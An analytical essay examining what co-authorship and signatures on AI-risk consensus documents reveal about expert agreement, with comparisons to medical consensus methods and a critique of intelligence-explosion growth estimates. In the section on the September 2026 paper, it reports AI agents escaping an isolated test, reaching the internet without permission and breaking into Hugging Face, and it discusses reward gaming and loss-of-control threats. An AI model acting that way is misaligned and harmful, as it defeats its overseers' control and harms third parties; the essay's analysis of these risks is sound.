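The paper seems to have appeared in *Science*'s Policy Forum, a section for articles about the policy implications of research. In *Engaging policy in science writing*, Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts studied all 220 articles that the section published from 2011 to 2015. They quote the journal's instruction that opinion is acceptable but "other views should be acknowledged", and say that outside experts review many of the articles, which implies that some don't get outside review. The sentence about a lack of consensus is what this instruction would produce, and the October 2023 abstract has no similar sentence.

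Reviewers of such an article can check whether the references support the claims, whether the proposals are clear and whether the authors have been fair to their opponents. They can't check a forecast the way they might check a statistical analysis, and they don't normally ask whether all 25 authors believe every sentence. So peer review makes the paper more careful, but it doesn't strengthen the co-authors' agreement as evidence.

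The paper is specific, which makes empty agreement harder. Ruhl and colleagues found that only 27% of the articles stated a clear position, named who should act and specified what they should do. Bengio and colleagues do all three. For example, they ask governments to require registration of the most powerful systems in development, and a co-author who disliked that idea would have noticed it.

Daniel Kahneman, who co-wrote the paper with Bengio and colleagues, can't have seen the final text. He died on 27 March 2024, about eight weeks before publication, and his co-authors pay tribute to him in the acknowledgements. Their reference list records a visit to a web page on 1 May, so they were still editing at least the references after his death. He had presumably approved an earlier draft. Readers can't tell how much changed afterwards, or when any of the other co-authors agreed to be named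 on the final text.

### What medicine does differently

Doctors often have to give advice before the evidence is conclusive, and medical researchers have developed formal ways of finding out how far experts agree.

The best known is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s for military forecasting. The organisers write a list of statements and ask each expert to rate them privately, often on a scale from 1 to 9. They then send everyone the distribution of ratings and the anonymous comments, and the experts rate the statements again. After two or three rounds, a statement counts as agreed if enough experts support it. *Defining consensus* (Diamond and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 100 Delphi studies and found that the median threshold was 75% among those using percentage agreement, and that about a quarter of the studies claiming to assess consensus never defined it.

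Suppose 40 AI experts rate the statement "Governments should license the most capable AI systems", and the organisers have decided beforehand that it passes if at least 75% of them rate it 7 or higher out of 9. In the first round, 24 experts (60%) do. A few change their minds after reading the comments, and the number rises to 29 (72.5%) in the second round. The organisers have to report that the statement failed, but readers still learn that a large majority supported it. A committee drafting a joint statement for the same 40 people might instead have changed "should" to "could" and published it with all 40 signatures.

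Delphi studies can also produce false agreement. If ten of the 16 people who opposed the statement in the first round skip the second, the same 24 supporters make up 80% of the remaining 30, and the statement passes even though nobody has changed their mind.

ACCORD is meant to expose this sort of problem. Gattrell and colleagues published the 35-item checklist in 2024 for reporting how a medical consensus came about. It covers how the organisers chose the panel and defined consensus, how many people answered in each round, and which statements the organisers changed or dropped. It doesn't require any particular method. The Singapore organisers could fill in most of it from their emails.

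The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) took a different approach in the consensus conferences it ran from 1977 to 2013. It recruited a panel of doctors, scientists and members of the public who had taken no public side on the question. Specialists presented their evidence to the panel at an open meeting. The panel then withdrew to write a draft, which it presented to the audience the next morning for criticism. The specialists who cared most about the answer could argue for it but not write it, whereas in the AI documents the same people usually do both.

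NIH panels could also publish their disagreements. In 1997 one panel considered whether women in their forties should have routine mammograms. The majority concluded that the evidence didn't justify recommending routine mammograms to all women in that age group. Some members disagreed, and their minority report appeared with the final statement.

| What readers can see | Singapore | IDAIS | *Science* paper | Delphi study that follows ACCORD | NIH conference |
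|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier wording | Only the previous edition | No | Yes, in the preprints | Yes, changes between rounds | Yes, the draft presented in public |
| Threshold for agreement | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Support for each claim | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Disagreement within the group | No | No | No | Yes, in the ratings | Sometimes, in a minority report |

These methods wouldn't suit every AI document. A Delphi study of a diplomatic statement would take months, and the participants might refuse to let anyone record their ratings. An NIH-style panel would need people who understand AI well but have no view on its dangers, and such people are now rare. But the *Singapore Consensus* is a list of research topics, which more than 100 experts could rate in an afternoon.

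### Wording that everyone can sign

How much a reader learns from a jointly signed sentence depends heavily on its verb. Suppose each of 25 co-authors has a private probability that humans will lose control of advanced AI, $p_1$ to $p_{25}$. An honest person might accept "may" if their probability is at least 5%, "will probably" if it is above 50%, and "will" only if it is at least 95%. Since everybody has to accept the sentence, their names on it show only that

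$$\min(p_1, \ldots, p_{25}) \ge t$$

where $t$ is the lowest probability at which the chosen word is honest. The least worried co-author therefore decides how strong the sentence can be.

Two groups of 25 people could hold very different views and still agree on the same wording. Suppose everyone in the first group puts the probability at 6%, while in the second, 24 people put it at 90% and one puts it at 6%. The average estimates are 6% and about 87%, but "may" is the strongest wording that all members of either group would accept. The second group's organisers therefore have to choose between keeping the dissenting author and writing "will probably".

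Climate scientists partly solve this problem by giving words fixed meanings. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The AI documents have no such scale.

Vague dates work much like vague verbs. The 2026 Singapore document warns that a major AI-assisted biological attack "may be possible within months or years". It would be hard to find an expert who denies this, or to imagine an event in the next few years that would prove it wrong.

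Numbers are harder to make vague, but it can be done. The *Science* paper calls for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. The Venice statement, which some of the same people signed, proposes international funds for safety research that should "eventually" reach a third of AI research and development. It sets no deadline and doesn't ask any particular company to pay.

Organisers can also agree to leave a subject out. The Singapore documents exclude research on AI policy, so an employee of Meta and a campaigner from ControlAI didn't have to discuss whether governments should restrict companies like Meta. The 2025 organisers are similarly careful about definitions. They explain how they use terms such as "alignment" and "intelligence", but say they don't claim their definitions are better than anyone else's.

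These texts sometimes go beyond their stated limits. Casper and Mindermann describe the 2026 edition as "not a policy document", but its executive summary includes a call for stronger incentives and accountability for AI developers. Most of the contributors probably agree with this, but a contributor might reasonably feel that helping to write a technical agenda doesn't mean endorsing regulation, just as a chemist who helps to list open problems in battery research hasn't endorsed higher petrol taxes.

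### Does a joint text hide disagreement?

The philosopher John Beatty thinks expert groups sometimes have good reasons to hide their disagreements. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), he examined a group of scientists who had to recommend a maximum acceptable dose of radiation. They could report how much they disagreed, or they could appear united and protect their authority. Beatty argues that members of such a group can jointly accept a position as the group's view without each of them believing it.

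An AI expert's signature is weaker evidence about the risks of AI if she signs because a public quarrel would delay regulation, rather than because she believes the text. In that case, readers learn something about her politics from the signature instead of something about the risks.

There is no direct evidence that co-authors hide their disagreements, and the closed procedures ensure that there won't be much, but they probably do sometimes. The 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed about automating AI research disagreed with one another, and 25 co-authors are unlikely to be free of such differences just because they have written a paper together. Co-authors also have the motive that Beatty describes, because politicians can easily ignore experts who contradict each other. But an expert who strongly rejects a text can refuse to sign it, so the disagreements that stay hidden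 are more likely to be about how probable the dangers are, or which proposals matter most, than about whether there is any danger.

Miriam Solomon, a philosopher who studied the NIH conferences, makes a different criticism in *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015). She argues that the conferences usually came too late to resolve a controversy, because the specialists had already reached a consensus, but could still spread the result and give it authority. This describes Singapore rather well, because its writers assembled the text from existing agendas and it mostly records what researchers were already recommending. A reader who knows those agendas should change their views very little on learning that their authors still support them. Solomon's criticism applies less to IDAIS. Chinese and Western scientists had no earlier joint position on AI safety to repeat, so their willingness to agree on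 any text in 2023 was new information, although perhaps more about diplomacy than about AI.

In *Three criteria for consensus conferences* (2016), the philosopher Jacob Stegenga proposed three tests for conferences meant to weigh evidence. The participants should consider all the available evidence, judge it by several relevant standards, and end up closer together in their assessments. He thought conferences could meet the first two fairly easily but would struggle with the third.

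Singapore does reasonably well on the first two within its narrow subject. Its writers drew on many sources, and the 2026 edition sets out advantages and challenges of current evaluation methods. It is much harder to tell whether the participants' views moved closer together. To show that, the organisers would have needed to ask people for their priorities before and after the meeting. They would also have needed a question whose answer meant rejecting some participants' preferences, because people can agree to a list that has room for everyone's topic without changing their opinions.

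The best reply to all three philosophers is that a minimal shared text is useful if readers know it is minimal. It may help a government official more to know what even the least worried of 25 experts will accept than what the average expert thinks, because most of the experts' disagreements don't affect a policy based on that minimum. If the least worried co-author of the *Science* paper still wants governments to be ready to halt the development of dangerous systems, that is worth knowing, whatever the others think. On this view, drafters who replace "will" with "may" are working out what the group has in common, rather than hiding anything.

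This reply seems right, especially for the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which at 22 words is too short to be mistaken for everything its signatories believe. It works less well for a long document with "consensus" in the title. IMDA's officials credited all the participants in Singapore with shared priorities, and Gardels described the Venice recommendations as the first consensus among leading scientists from East and West on common ground for regulating AI. Both were close to the process, but neither warned readers that the text was a minimum. An official who reads only their articles will probably overestimate how much the experts agreed on.

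Conveners could prevent this and still keep their joint texts by adding a page that lists the main questions on which participants disagreed, with no names attached. The interim International AI Safety Report already aimed to identify such questions in 2024, and the Singapore organisers used the International AI Safety Report as their starting point.

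## What a co-author or signatory vouches for

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, co-wrote *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) with 21 others. In the supplementary materials, she and her co-authors estimate that one developer could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers once AI systems are skilled enough at AI research. A reader can't tell from the byline whether she checked that calculation, trusted a colleague who had, or left it to whoever wrote the supplement.

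### What authors formally promise

Medical journals have unusually explicit rules about what authors vouch for. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires every author to meet four conditions: contribute substantially to the work, help write or critically revise the text, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of the work. Being accountable means making sure that someone properly investigates any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part. Authors should also know which co-authors are responsible for which parts.

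None of the four conditions mentions belief. An author who accepts responsibility for a colleague's statistics promises to help investigate if a reader finds an error, but she doesn't claim to have redone the analysis. The committee also advises editors to ask for written permission from everyone thanked in the acknowledgements, because readers may take a thank-you as an endorsement.

*Science* requires every author to agree to be listed and to approve the manuscript. Readers of the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues can therefore infer at least that its authors were willing to have it published, although Kahneman can't have approved the final version.

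The September 2026 paper and the Singapore documents didn't appear in a journal, so no journal editor held their authors to rules like these. In the September paper's acknowledgements and endnotes, the co-authors don't say who wrote what or whether each of them accepts every claim. Asterisks mark the first and last authors listed, Alan Chan and Sören Mindermann, presumably because they led the work.

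### What the disclaimers rule out

Singapore contributors speak in their individual capacities, according to a disclaimer that Casper and Mindermann kept in 2026. The disclaimer protects employers. If anything, it implies that the text expresses the contributors' own views, not that any of them might disagree with it.

According to the Greek outlet Infocom, the company scientists who signed the September paper in a personal capacity were Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and Eric Horvitz. The byline lists only a company affiliation for each. Another co-author, the economist Anton Korinek, lists both Anthropic and the University of Virginia, while Dawn Song lists only Berkeley. As in Singapore, signing in a personal capacity does not show how much of the paper a person has examined.

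Eight experts reviewed *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper on capabilities and risks for the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The government thanked them by name but included a disclaimer that the paper didn't represent their views, because they "only provided comments for consideration".

Two of the eight, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Sara Hooker, are also named in the 2026 Singapore document. Bengio sat on the steering committee, but Hooker was an ordinary contributor, and the only role the organisers describe for ordinary contributors is giving feedback on drafts. Hooker commented on a British draft, and the government told readers not to count her as a supporter. She presumably also commented on a Singaporean draft, but there the organisers listed her as a contributor to what they call "a scientific consensus". She may well agree with every word of the second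 document, but readers can't infer that from what she did, because as far as they know she did much the same thing both times.

### What the sentences commit people to

Even a co-author who believes every sentence of a paper vouches only for its literal claims, many of which are weaker than they look. The September co-authors write that policymakers should obtain visibility into automated AI research, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for one. But they mostly write that policymakers should *consider* specific measures, such as a limit on how far AI capabilities can increase within a given period.

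The word "consider" matters here because a co-author who suspected that a speed limit would be unworkable could still honestly agree that governments should look into it. GovAI's online summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* omits the word and lists "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth" as an example of what policymakers should urgently prioritise. It also omits "consider" from the proposal to place auditors inside AI companies. It isn't clear whether all 22 co-authors approved the summary.

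This also weakens the argument that company employees signed against their employers' interests. OpenAI loses much less if its chief scientist asks governments to think about a speed limit than if he asks them to impose one.

Journalists can make the claims stronger again. Olson wrote that, according to the paper, AI models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion, but the co-authors wrote that automation "could" or "might soon" trigger one. Olson reported further down that they consider it far from certain, but someone who read only the first few paragraphs would credit Hinton and Pachocki with a prediction they hadn't made.

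Some sentences only report other people's research. For example, the co-authors cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of how much AI progress speeds up when the research workforce grows, and in the supplementary materials they list several reasons why the true figure could be higher or lower. By signing, they vouch that the estimates exist, are relevant and are fairly described, which an author could honestly do while thinking the estimates are wrong.

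### Three accounts of sign-off

The simplest account is that each author believes the whole text. Most newspaper readers probably assume this, and it would make the author list most valuable, since 22 people would support every claim. The main objection is that few people could judge the whole text for themselves. The September paper covers the economics of research, biological and cyber attacks, military deterrence and constitutional checks on power. If a computer scientist sincerely believes the passage on deterrence, it is probably because she trusts the co-author who wrote it, so her agreement isn't an independent judgment.

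The philosopher Haixin Dang defends a weaker requirement in *Do Collaborators in Science Need to Agree?* (2019). She argues that collaborators can disagree about the reasons for a shared conclusion, and that having different reasons often benefits the group. For example, two authors can sincerely sign a recommendation that companies report how much of their research is automated. One might support it because she expects an intelligence explosion, while the other might think an explosion unlikely but worry about a few companies becoming too powerful.

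If authors sign in this way, their names are better evidence for the recommendation than for the argument published with it. This helps a reader who has already weighed that argument, because the second author may support the recommendation for reasons the text doesn't give. It would help more if she explained those reasons.

Dang and Liam Kofi Bright go further in *Scientific Conclusions Need Not Be Accurate, Justified, or Believed by Their Authors* (2021). They discuss the physicist William Henry Bragg, whose early twentieth-century work on X-rays broke the usual norms for making assertions but was still good science. In their view, a research community does better if its members can propose bold claims for others to test without first being convinced themselves.

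This argument is persuasive for papers that scientists write for one another, but much less so for documents addressed to governments, because a minister can't run the experiment that would show a bold claim to be false. A scientist who told heads of state that they must act urgently, and later explained that she had only been suggesting an idea for discussion, would rightly lose their trust. Readers of a policy paper are entitled to expect its authors to believe at least the main conclusion.

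On another account, each author vouches only for the parts they are competent to judge. This fits the ICMJE rule that authors should know who is responsible for what. For example, the September co-authors state that AI systems' share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits to over 80% in under 18 months. Jack Clark can answer for this figure because he co-wrote the report it comes from, but Greaves and Hinton have no obvious way to check it.

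The most important claims span several fields. Somebody has to judge whether the computer science, economics and politics together justify telling governments to treat AI safety as an urgent priority. Nobody vouches for that judgement if each author vouches only for their own part. Without a statement of contributions, readers also have to guess from each person's career who took responsibility for which part.

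The third account starts from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's work on collective belief. For Gilbert, a group believes something when its members jointly commit to believing it *as a body*, whether or not each of them believes it privately. But a member who later contradicts the group in public, without making clear she is speaking only for herself, lets the others down and gives them grounds to complain.

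K. Brad Wray replied in *Collective Belief and Acceptance* (2001) that Gilbert was describing acceptance rather than belief. A group can adopt a position because it serves the group's goals, but a person can't decide to believe something because it would be useful. Beatty's radiation scientists fit this description, since they could present a united position without each believing it.

The strongest objection to this account is that, if Wray is right, the names are almost worthless as evidence, because a group that wants AI regulated would accept a helpful text whether or not it was true. It is also doubtful that 22 people who once wrote a paper together are a group in the required sense, since they have no continuing organisation whose position the paper could express. The account fits IDAIS better, because many of the same scientists meet repeatedly and negotiate joint statements.

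Probably no single account is right for every name. Chan and Mindermann may believe nearly everything in the September paper, while a famous co-author who joined late may believe the conclusion and have checked only a few paragraphs. Suppose an author who has judged a claim for herself would sign with a probability of 60% if it is true and 30% if it is false. An author who leaves the claim to colleagues would sign with a probability of 50% either way. (These numbers are invented.) A reader who can't tell which kind of author she is looking at, and thinks both equally likely, should use

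$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.55}{0.40} \approx 1.4$$

A reader who started at 20% would move to about 26%, or to 33% if she knew that the author had personally judged the claim.

### How a group can support every step but not the conclusion

Combining authors' judgements can produce odder results than considering each author alone. In *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers* (2018), Bright, Dang and Remco Heesen draw on a well-known voting paradox to ask how collaborators should decide which claims to put in a joint text.

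Three authors might write a paper arguing that an intelligence explosion is coming soon. That conclusion needs two premises. The first is that AI systems will soon be able to do nearly all AI research, and the second is that research would then keep accelerating instead of running into diminishing returns.

| | AI will soon do nearly all AI research | Research would then keep accelerating | An explosion is coming soon |
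|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Author B | Yes | No | No |
| Author C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Each of the three authors holds consistent views, but the majority positions contradict each other. If the authors vote on every sentence, they will publish both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. If they vote only on the premises and then draw the conclusion, they will publish a conclusion that two of the three think is false. If they require unanimity, they can't publish any of the three claims.

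Bright, Dang and Heesen favour a majority vote on each sentence. They separate what a group should write from what it believes, and they accept that some authors will not endorse every sentence that appears under their names. This seems reasonable for a paper that reports separate findings. It is harder to accept for a policy paper that argues for a conclusion, because most readers care about that conclusion and will assume that the authors do too.

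Co-authors rarely hold formal votes, but they can reach the same result as a vote without noticing. Specialists approve the sections they know about, and the lead writers then draw the conclusion that seems to follow from those sections.

The problem can get worse with more steps. The September co-authors discuss five things that might prevent an intelligence explosion: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power, shortages of data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as long training runs. Suppose a group has 20 authors, and for each obstacle a different four think it would stop the explosion. Then 16 of the 20 (80%) would agree that any given obstacle won't stop it, but all 20 would think one of them will, so nobody would support the conclusion that an explosion will happen. This is the most extreme case possible with those numbers. Real doubts would overlap,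 because someone sceptical about computing power is often sceptical about data too.

The actual paper's hedged wording mostly avoids the paradox. Suppose Author A gives each premise an 80% chance, while B and C each give one premise 80% and the other 20%. If the premises are independent, A puts the chance of an explosion at 64%, and B and C put it at 16%. All three can honestly write that AI research "could" trigger an explosion, but a government that would act on a 64% risk might not act on a 16% one.

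### What signatories of the pause letter thought

Besides reading philosophers on what a signature might mean, we can ask the people who sign. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed. Early identity checks were poor, and Yann LeCun, who disagreed with the letter, was listed as a signatory without his consent.

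Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, contacted roughly the first hundred signatories and interviewed those willing to talk. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they let the interviewees approve how the paper represented them. Will Knight summarised the findings in *Wired* that August. Many of the interviewees didn't expect a six-month pause to happen, or didn't think it would achieve much. Relatively few believed AI was about to threaten humanity's existence, although most press coverage had focused on that danger. A common worry was that competition between companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI was making them release AI systems too fast.

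So these people's signatures were decent evidence that they were worried about the pace of AI development, but poor evidence that they supported a six-month pause, the letter's only concrete demand.

Interviews like these can show that people sign for very different reasons, but not what percentage of all signatories signed for each one. The interviewees were volunteers from among the earliest signatories, who may differ from the thousands who signed later. They also spoke after weeks of coverage that made the letter sound apocalyptic, so some may have played down fears they had when they signed.

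A co-author's name on a paper should match her opinions more closely than a signatory's name on the letter does. Signatories could not change the letter's text, so a person who agreed with its general message but not with the pause had to choose between signing something slightly wrong and staying silent. Signing took a minute, and one more name among thousands attracted little attention. A co-author can ask for a sentence to be changed, and journalists may call her about the paper afterwards.

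The gap is probably smallest for the people who wrote most of the draft. A busy and eminent scientist who receives a nearly finished paper a week before the deadline is more like a letter's signatory. She can object to a sentence she finds intolerable but is unlikely to ask for a new argument. Outsiders don't know how many of the September co-authors, if any, joined this way. The IDAIS signatories are somewhere in between, because they attended the meetings but had to accept wording that suited scientists from several countries.

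### Being named and having checked

A long list of names guarantees little about checking, as a small error in the Singapore document shows. In the executive summary, Casper and Mindermann cite "Bucknall et al, 2005" for the claim that rivals often share an interest in research on AI's risks, but the paper came out in 2025. The wrong year appears three times in the opening pages and also in the preprint, even though Ben Bucknall is one of the listed contributors.

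If each of the 94 ordinary contributors had a 5% chance of noticing and reporting the mistake, the chance that none of them would do so was $0.95^{94}$, or less than 1%. If each had a 1% chance, it was about 39%. The 1% assumption seems closer to the truth, which suggests that most contributors didn't read these pages closely or didn't bother to report a typing error.

A wrong year is harmless, and people who skim past citations may still read the surrounding claims carefully. The writers could also have added the citation after the last round of comments. In that case the contributors couldn't have caught the error, because they hadn't seen the final text of the opening pages published with their names.

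## What each field contributes to the argument

A computer scientist or an expert on military deterrence can publish an opinion on whether an AI race would start a war while knowing very little about the other's field. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne called this "epistemic trespassing" in a 2019 paper of that name. He argues that experts often pass judgement in fields where they lack the evidence or skill to judge well. One remedy is to work with people who have that evidence or skill.

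Arguments about AI risk start with forecasts of what machines will be able to do, move on to how companies and states will use them, and end with laws and treaties. Nobody is an expert on all of that, so it is hard to make such an argument without going outside one's own field. A mixed team helps if it includes a competent person for each important claim and that person actually judged the claim. Readers can check roughly whether the team has the right people, but it is much harder to find out whether those people judged the claims.

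### The *Science* paper, claim by claim

Bengio and colleagues write that every year investment in training AI models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Technology companies also had enough cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI systems might outperform people in many critical domains within this decade or the next.

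They then argue that nobody knows how to give such systems reliable goals. Developers train AI with a reward signal that usually captures only part of what they want, so a system may learn to satisfy the signal instead of doing what they intended. If the system is also good at hacking and persuasion, people may be unable to stop it. They may not try, because a company or an army that pays people to check every AI decision could lose to a rival that doesn't. Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, and governments' rules barely deal with autonomous systems.

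The table matches seven of the paper's claims with the fields competent to judge them. The matching took some guesswork, as did the earlier author counts. Bold type marks where the team lacks expertise.

| Claim | Field | Authors placed to judge it | Evidence in the references |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could outperform people in many critical domains this decade or next | Machine learning | Bengio, Hinton and most of the others | Trends in spending, chips and algorithms |
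| AI systems may pursue goals nobody intended | Machine learning | Russell, Dragan, Abbeel, Krueger | Theory and laboratory experiments |
| Such systems might evade human control | Computer security | Song | The history of computer worms, early tests of AI agents |
| Competition could force companies and armies to hand decisions to AI | Economics, military studies | Hadfield for companies, **nobody for armies** | Two papers on the risks of AI, with three of the computer scientists among their authors |
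| AI might make pandemic pathogens widely accessible | Biology | **Nobody** | An experiment at RAND, methods for testing AI models |
| Governments' current plans fall critically short | Law, public policy | Hadfield, Xue, Gao, Acharya | Official policies, research on governance |
| At least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use | Science policy | Xue | One 2021 paper by machine-learning researchers |

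The team has deep expertise in computing but little in most other subjects. Its claim about competition concerns how companies and armies behave, but the team supports it with papers by Krueger, Maharaj, Russell and their colleagues, who mostly study AI. This is close to Ballantyne's worry. The claim may well be right, but the reference list doesn't show that anyone tested it against what economists or military historians know.

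The gap in biology matters less. Removing every mention of pathogens would still leave concerns about hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and the recommendations would hardly change.

Bengio and colleagues give no reference for a more important claim, that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". Someone who rejected this could accept every forecast in the paper and still oppose its proposals. An economist would want to know how much harm premature regulation might do, for instance by delaying medicines. The paper gives no estimate, although Hadfield, who knows economics, and Kahneman, who spent his career studying how people judge risks, could have worked on the question.

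### The September 2026 paper, claim by claim

In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Chan and colleagues make a narrower argument with more steps. AI systems already do a lot of AI research. According to Anthropic, AI systems did 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. The length of task that AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and Chan and colleagues write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI systems could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. They also report weaknesses, such as GPT-6 failing some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete.

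The co-authors argue that progress could speed up enormously if AI systems take over the research completely. They focus on software because a company can put an improved AI system to work on the next improvement almost immediately, whereas new chips need factories that take years to build. Very fast progress would be dangerous because society might not have time to adapt, people might lose control of the AI systems, and whoever controlled those systems might escape the usual checks on power.

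| Claim | Field | Authors placed to judge it | Evidence in the references |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it | Machine learning | Pachocki, Clark, Hinton, Bengio, Clune | Company reports, measurements of task length |
| Diminishing returns would not stop progress from accelerating | Economics of growth | Korinek, Manning, Hammond; Davidson and Eth have also studied it | Estimates by Ho and Whitfill |
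| Hard-to-automate tasks need not stop it either | Economics of growth | Korinek, Davidson | A model that Davidson and Korinek built with two others |
| Biological threats could outrun defences | Biology, public health | Horvitz, in part | A RAND paper on attack and defence in biology |
| People could lose control of AI systems that build their successors | Machine learning, computer security | Bengio, Song, Pachocki | OpenAI's reports, an outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident |
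| A modest lead in AI could become a decisive military one | International security | **Nobody** | A RAND report |
| Automation could make it easier to seize power within a state | Constitutional law | Winter | Two papers, one co-written by Winter and one by Davidson |

Horvitz is listed under Microsoft, but he trained as both a doctor and a computer scientist. Readers who judge which fields are represented from the byline alone will sometimes miss expertise like this, or credit someone with expertise they don't have.

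The Hugging Face incident is the paper's most concrete evidence about control. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work on a cybersecurity test in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators examined the case, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's scientist for the account. Readers have to rely more on the companies for the automation claim, because much of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which employ Clark and Pachocki.

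As in the *Science* paper, the recommendations depend on a judgement about priorities. The co-authors admit that an intelligence explosion is uncertain but argue that the stakes make it urgent anyway. Whether that follows is partly a question of ethics and decision theory, and Greaves has written extensively on how to set priorities under uncertainty. Few policy papers on AI have a co-author whose field covers this step, but the argument for it here is only a sentence or two long, so there is little for her to check.

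### When does progress feed on itself?

Of the claims in the table, the second depends most on economists. Chan and colleagues start from full automation, in which AI systems do all of a company's AI research. Better software lets the same computers run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, and these researchers improve the software again. But discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

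Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, *r*. If doubling the total effort that has gone into AI software makes the software twice as good, *r* is 1. If it makes the software four times as good, *r* is 2. "Twice as good" usually means the software needs half as much computing power to reach the same performance.

The next table shows how long each doubling of software quality takes, assuming that the first takes 12 months, the workforce grows in proportion to software quality, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research.

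| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

At exactly 1, the growing workforce makes up for the harder problems and progress stays steady. Above 1, the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, so each doubling arrives sooner than the one before. Below 1, AI systems still improve their successors, but each improvement takes longer.

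In the supplementary materials, the co-authors use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

*A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder. Under full automation, the co-authors assume that *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of software quality is then

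$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

It rises over time only if λ is greater than β, which means that *r*, or λ/β, must be above 1.

The co-authors took their values of *r* from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers published in three subfields of AI as a stand-in for research effort, and compared its growth with the pace of software improvements. Their central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are much wider: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, the only interval entirely above 1.

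Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality should then take about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume that the first takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace, and add up nine doublings:

$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.76^{9}}{1 - 0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of today's progress would take about five weeks. Olson reported this as a scenario in which a year's advances happen "in a matter of weeks", but left out the assumptions behind it.

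The assumptions are strong, and the co-authors state many of them. One is that *r* stays at its estimated level, and another is that shortages of computing power or data don't slow progress. They warn that the estimates come from years when computing power was also growing quickly, so some gains credited to better software may have come from more computing power, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make them too low. Economists have tested the equation only on growth of a few percent a year, and taken literally it predicts infinite progress in a finite time.

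The projection has another problem that the co-authors don't discuss. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, yet they write in the main text that extra researchers might duplicate each other's work, which would make λ less than 1. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that values above 1 are unrealistic and say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately. They hope the ratio is more reliable, but the 17 months depend on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. This doesn't change the conclusion much, but it shows that the projection is less solid than the range for *r* suggests.

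### Computing power

Limited computing power could overturn the conclusion, because AI researchers need it to run experiments and an automated workforce of millions would have to share the same computers.

In their appendix, Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the research input at an AI company. They base this on OpenAI's 2024 budget, which, before their adjustments, had roughly $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries. In a common economic model where labour can partly replace computing power, extra automated researchers then have only a third of the effect. Ho and Whitfill conclude that all their estimates of *r* should be divided by three, which puts them all below 1.

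Putting this into the September paper's calculation would make each doubling of software quality take about 46% longer than the last, and the nine doublings would take more than 23 years instead of 17 months.

Chan and colleagues don't mention the cut. They deal with computing power separately, describe the evidence as mixed, and cite Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, on whether extra labour can make up for a fixed supply of computers. If it can do so easily, an explosion just requires *r* to exceed 1. If labour and computing power are strong complements, like drivers and taxis, an explosion requires discoveries to get easier as software improves. But in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without any automation. Whitfill and Wu's data suggest that labour can replace computing power if small experiments are informative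 enough, but not if experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs.

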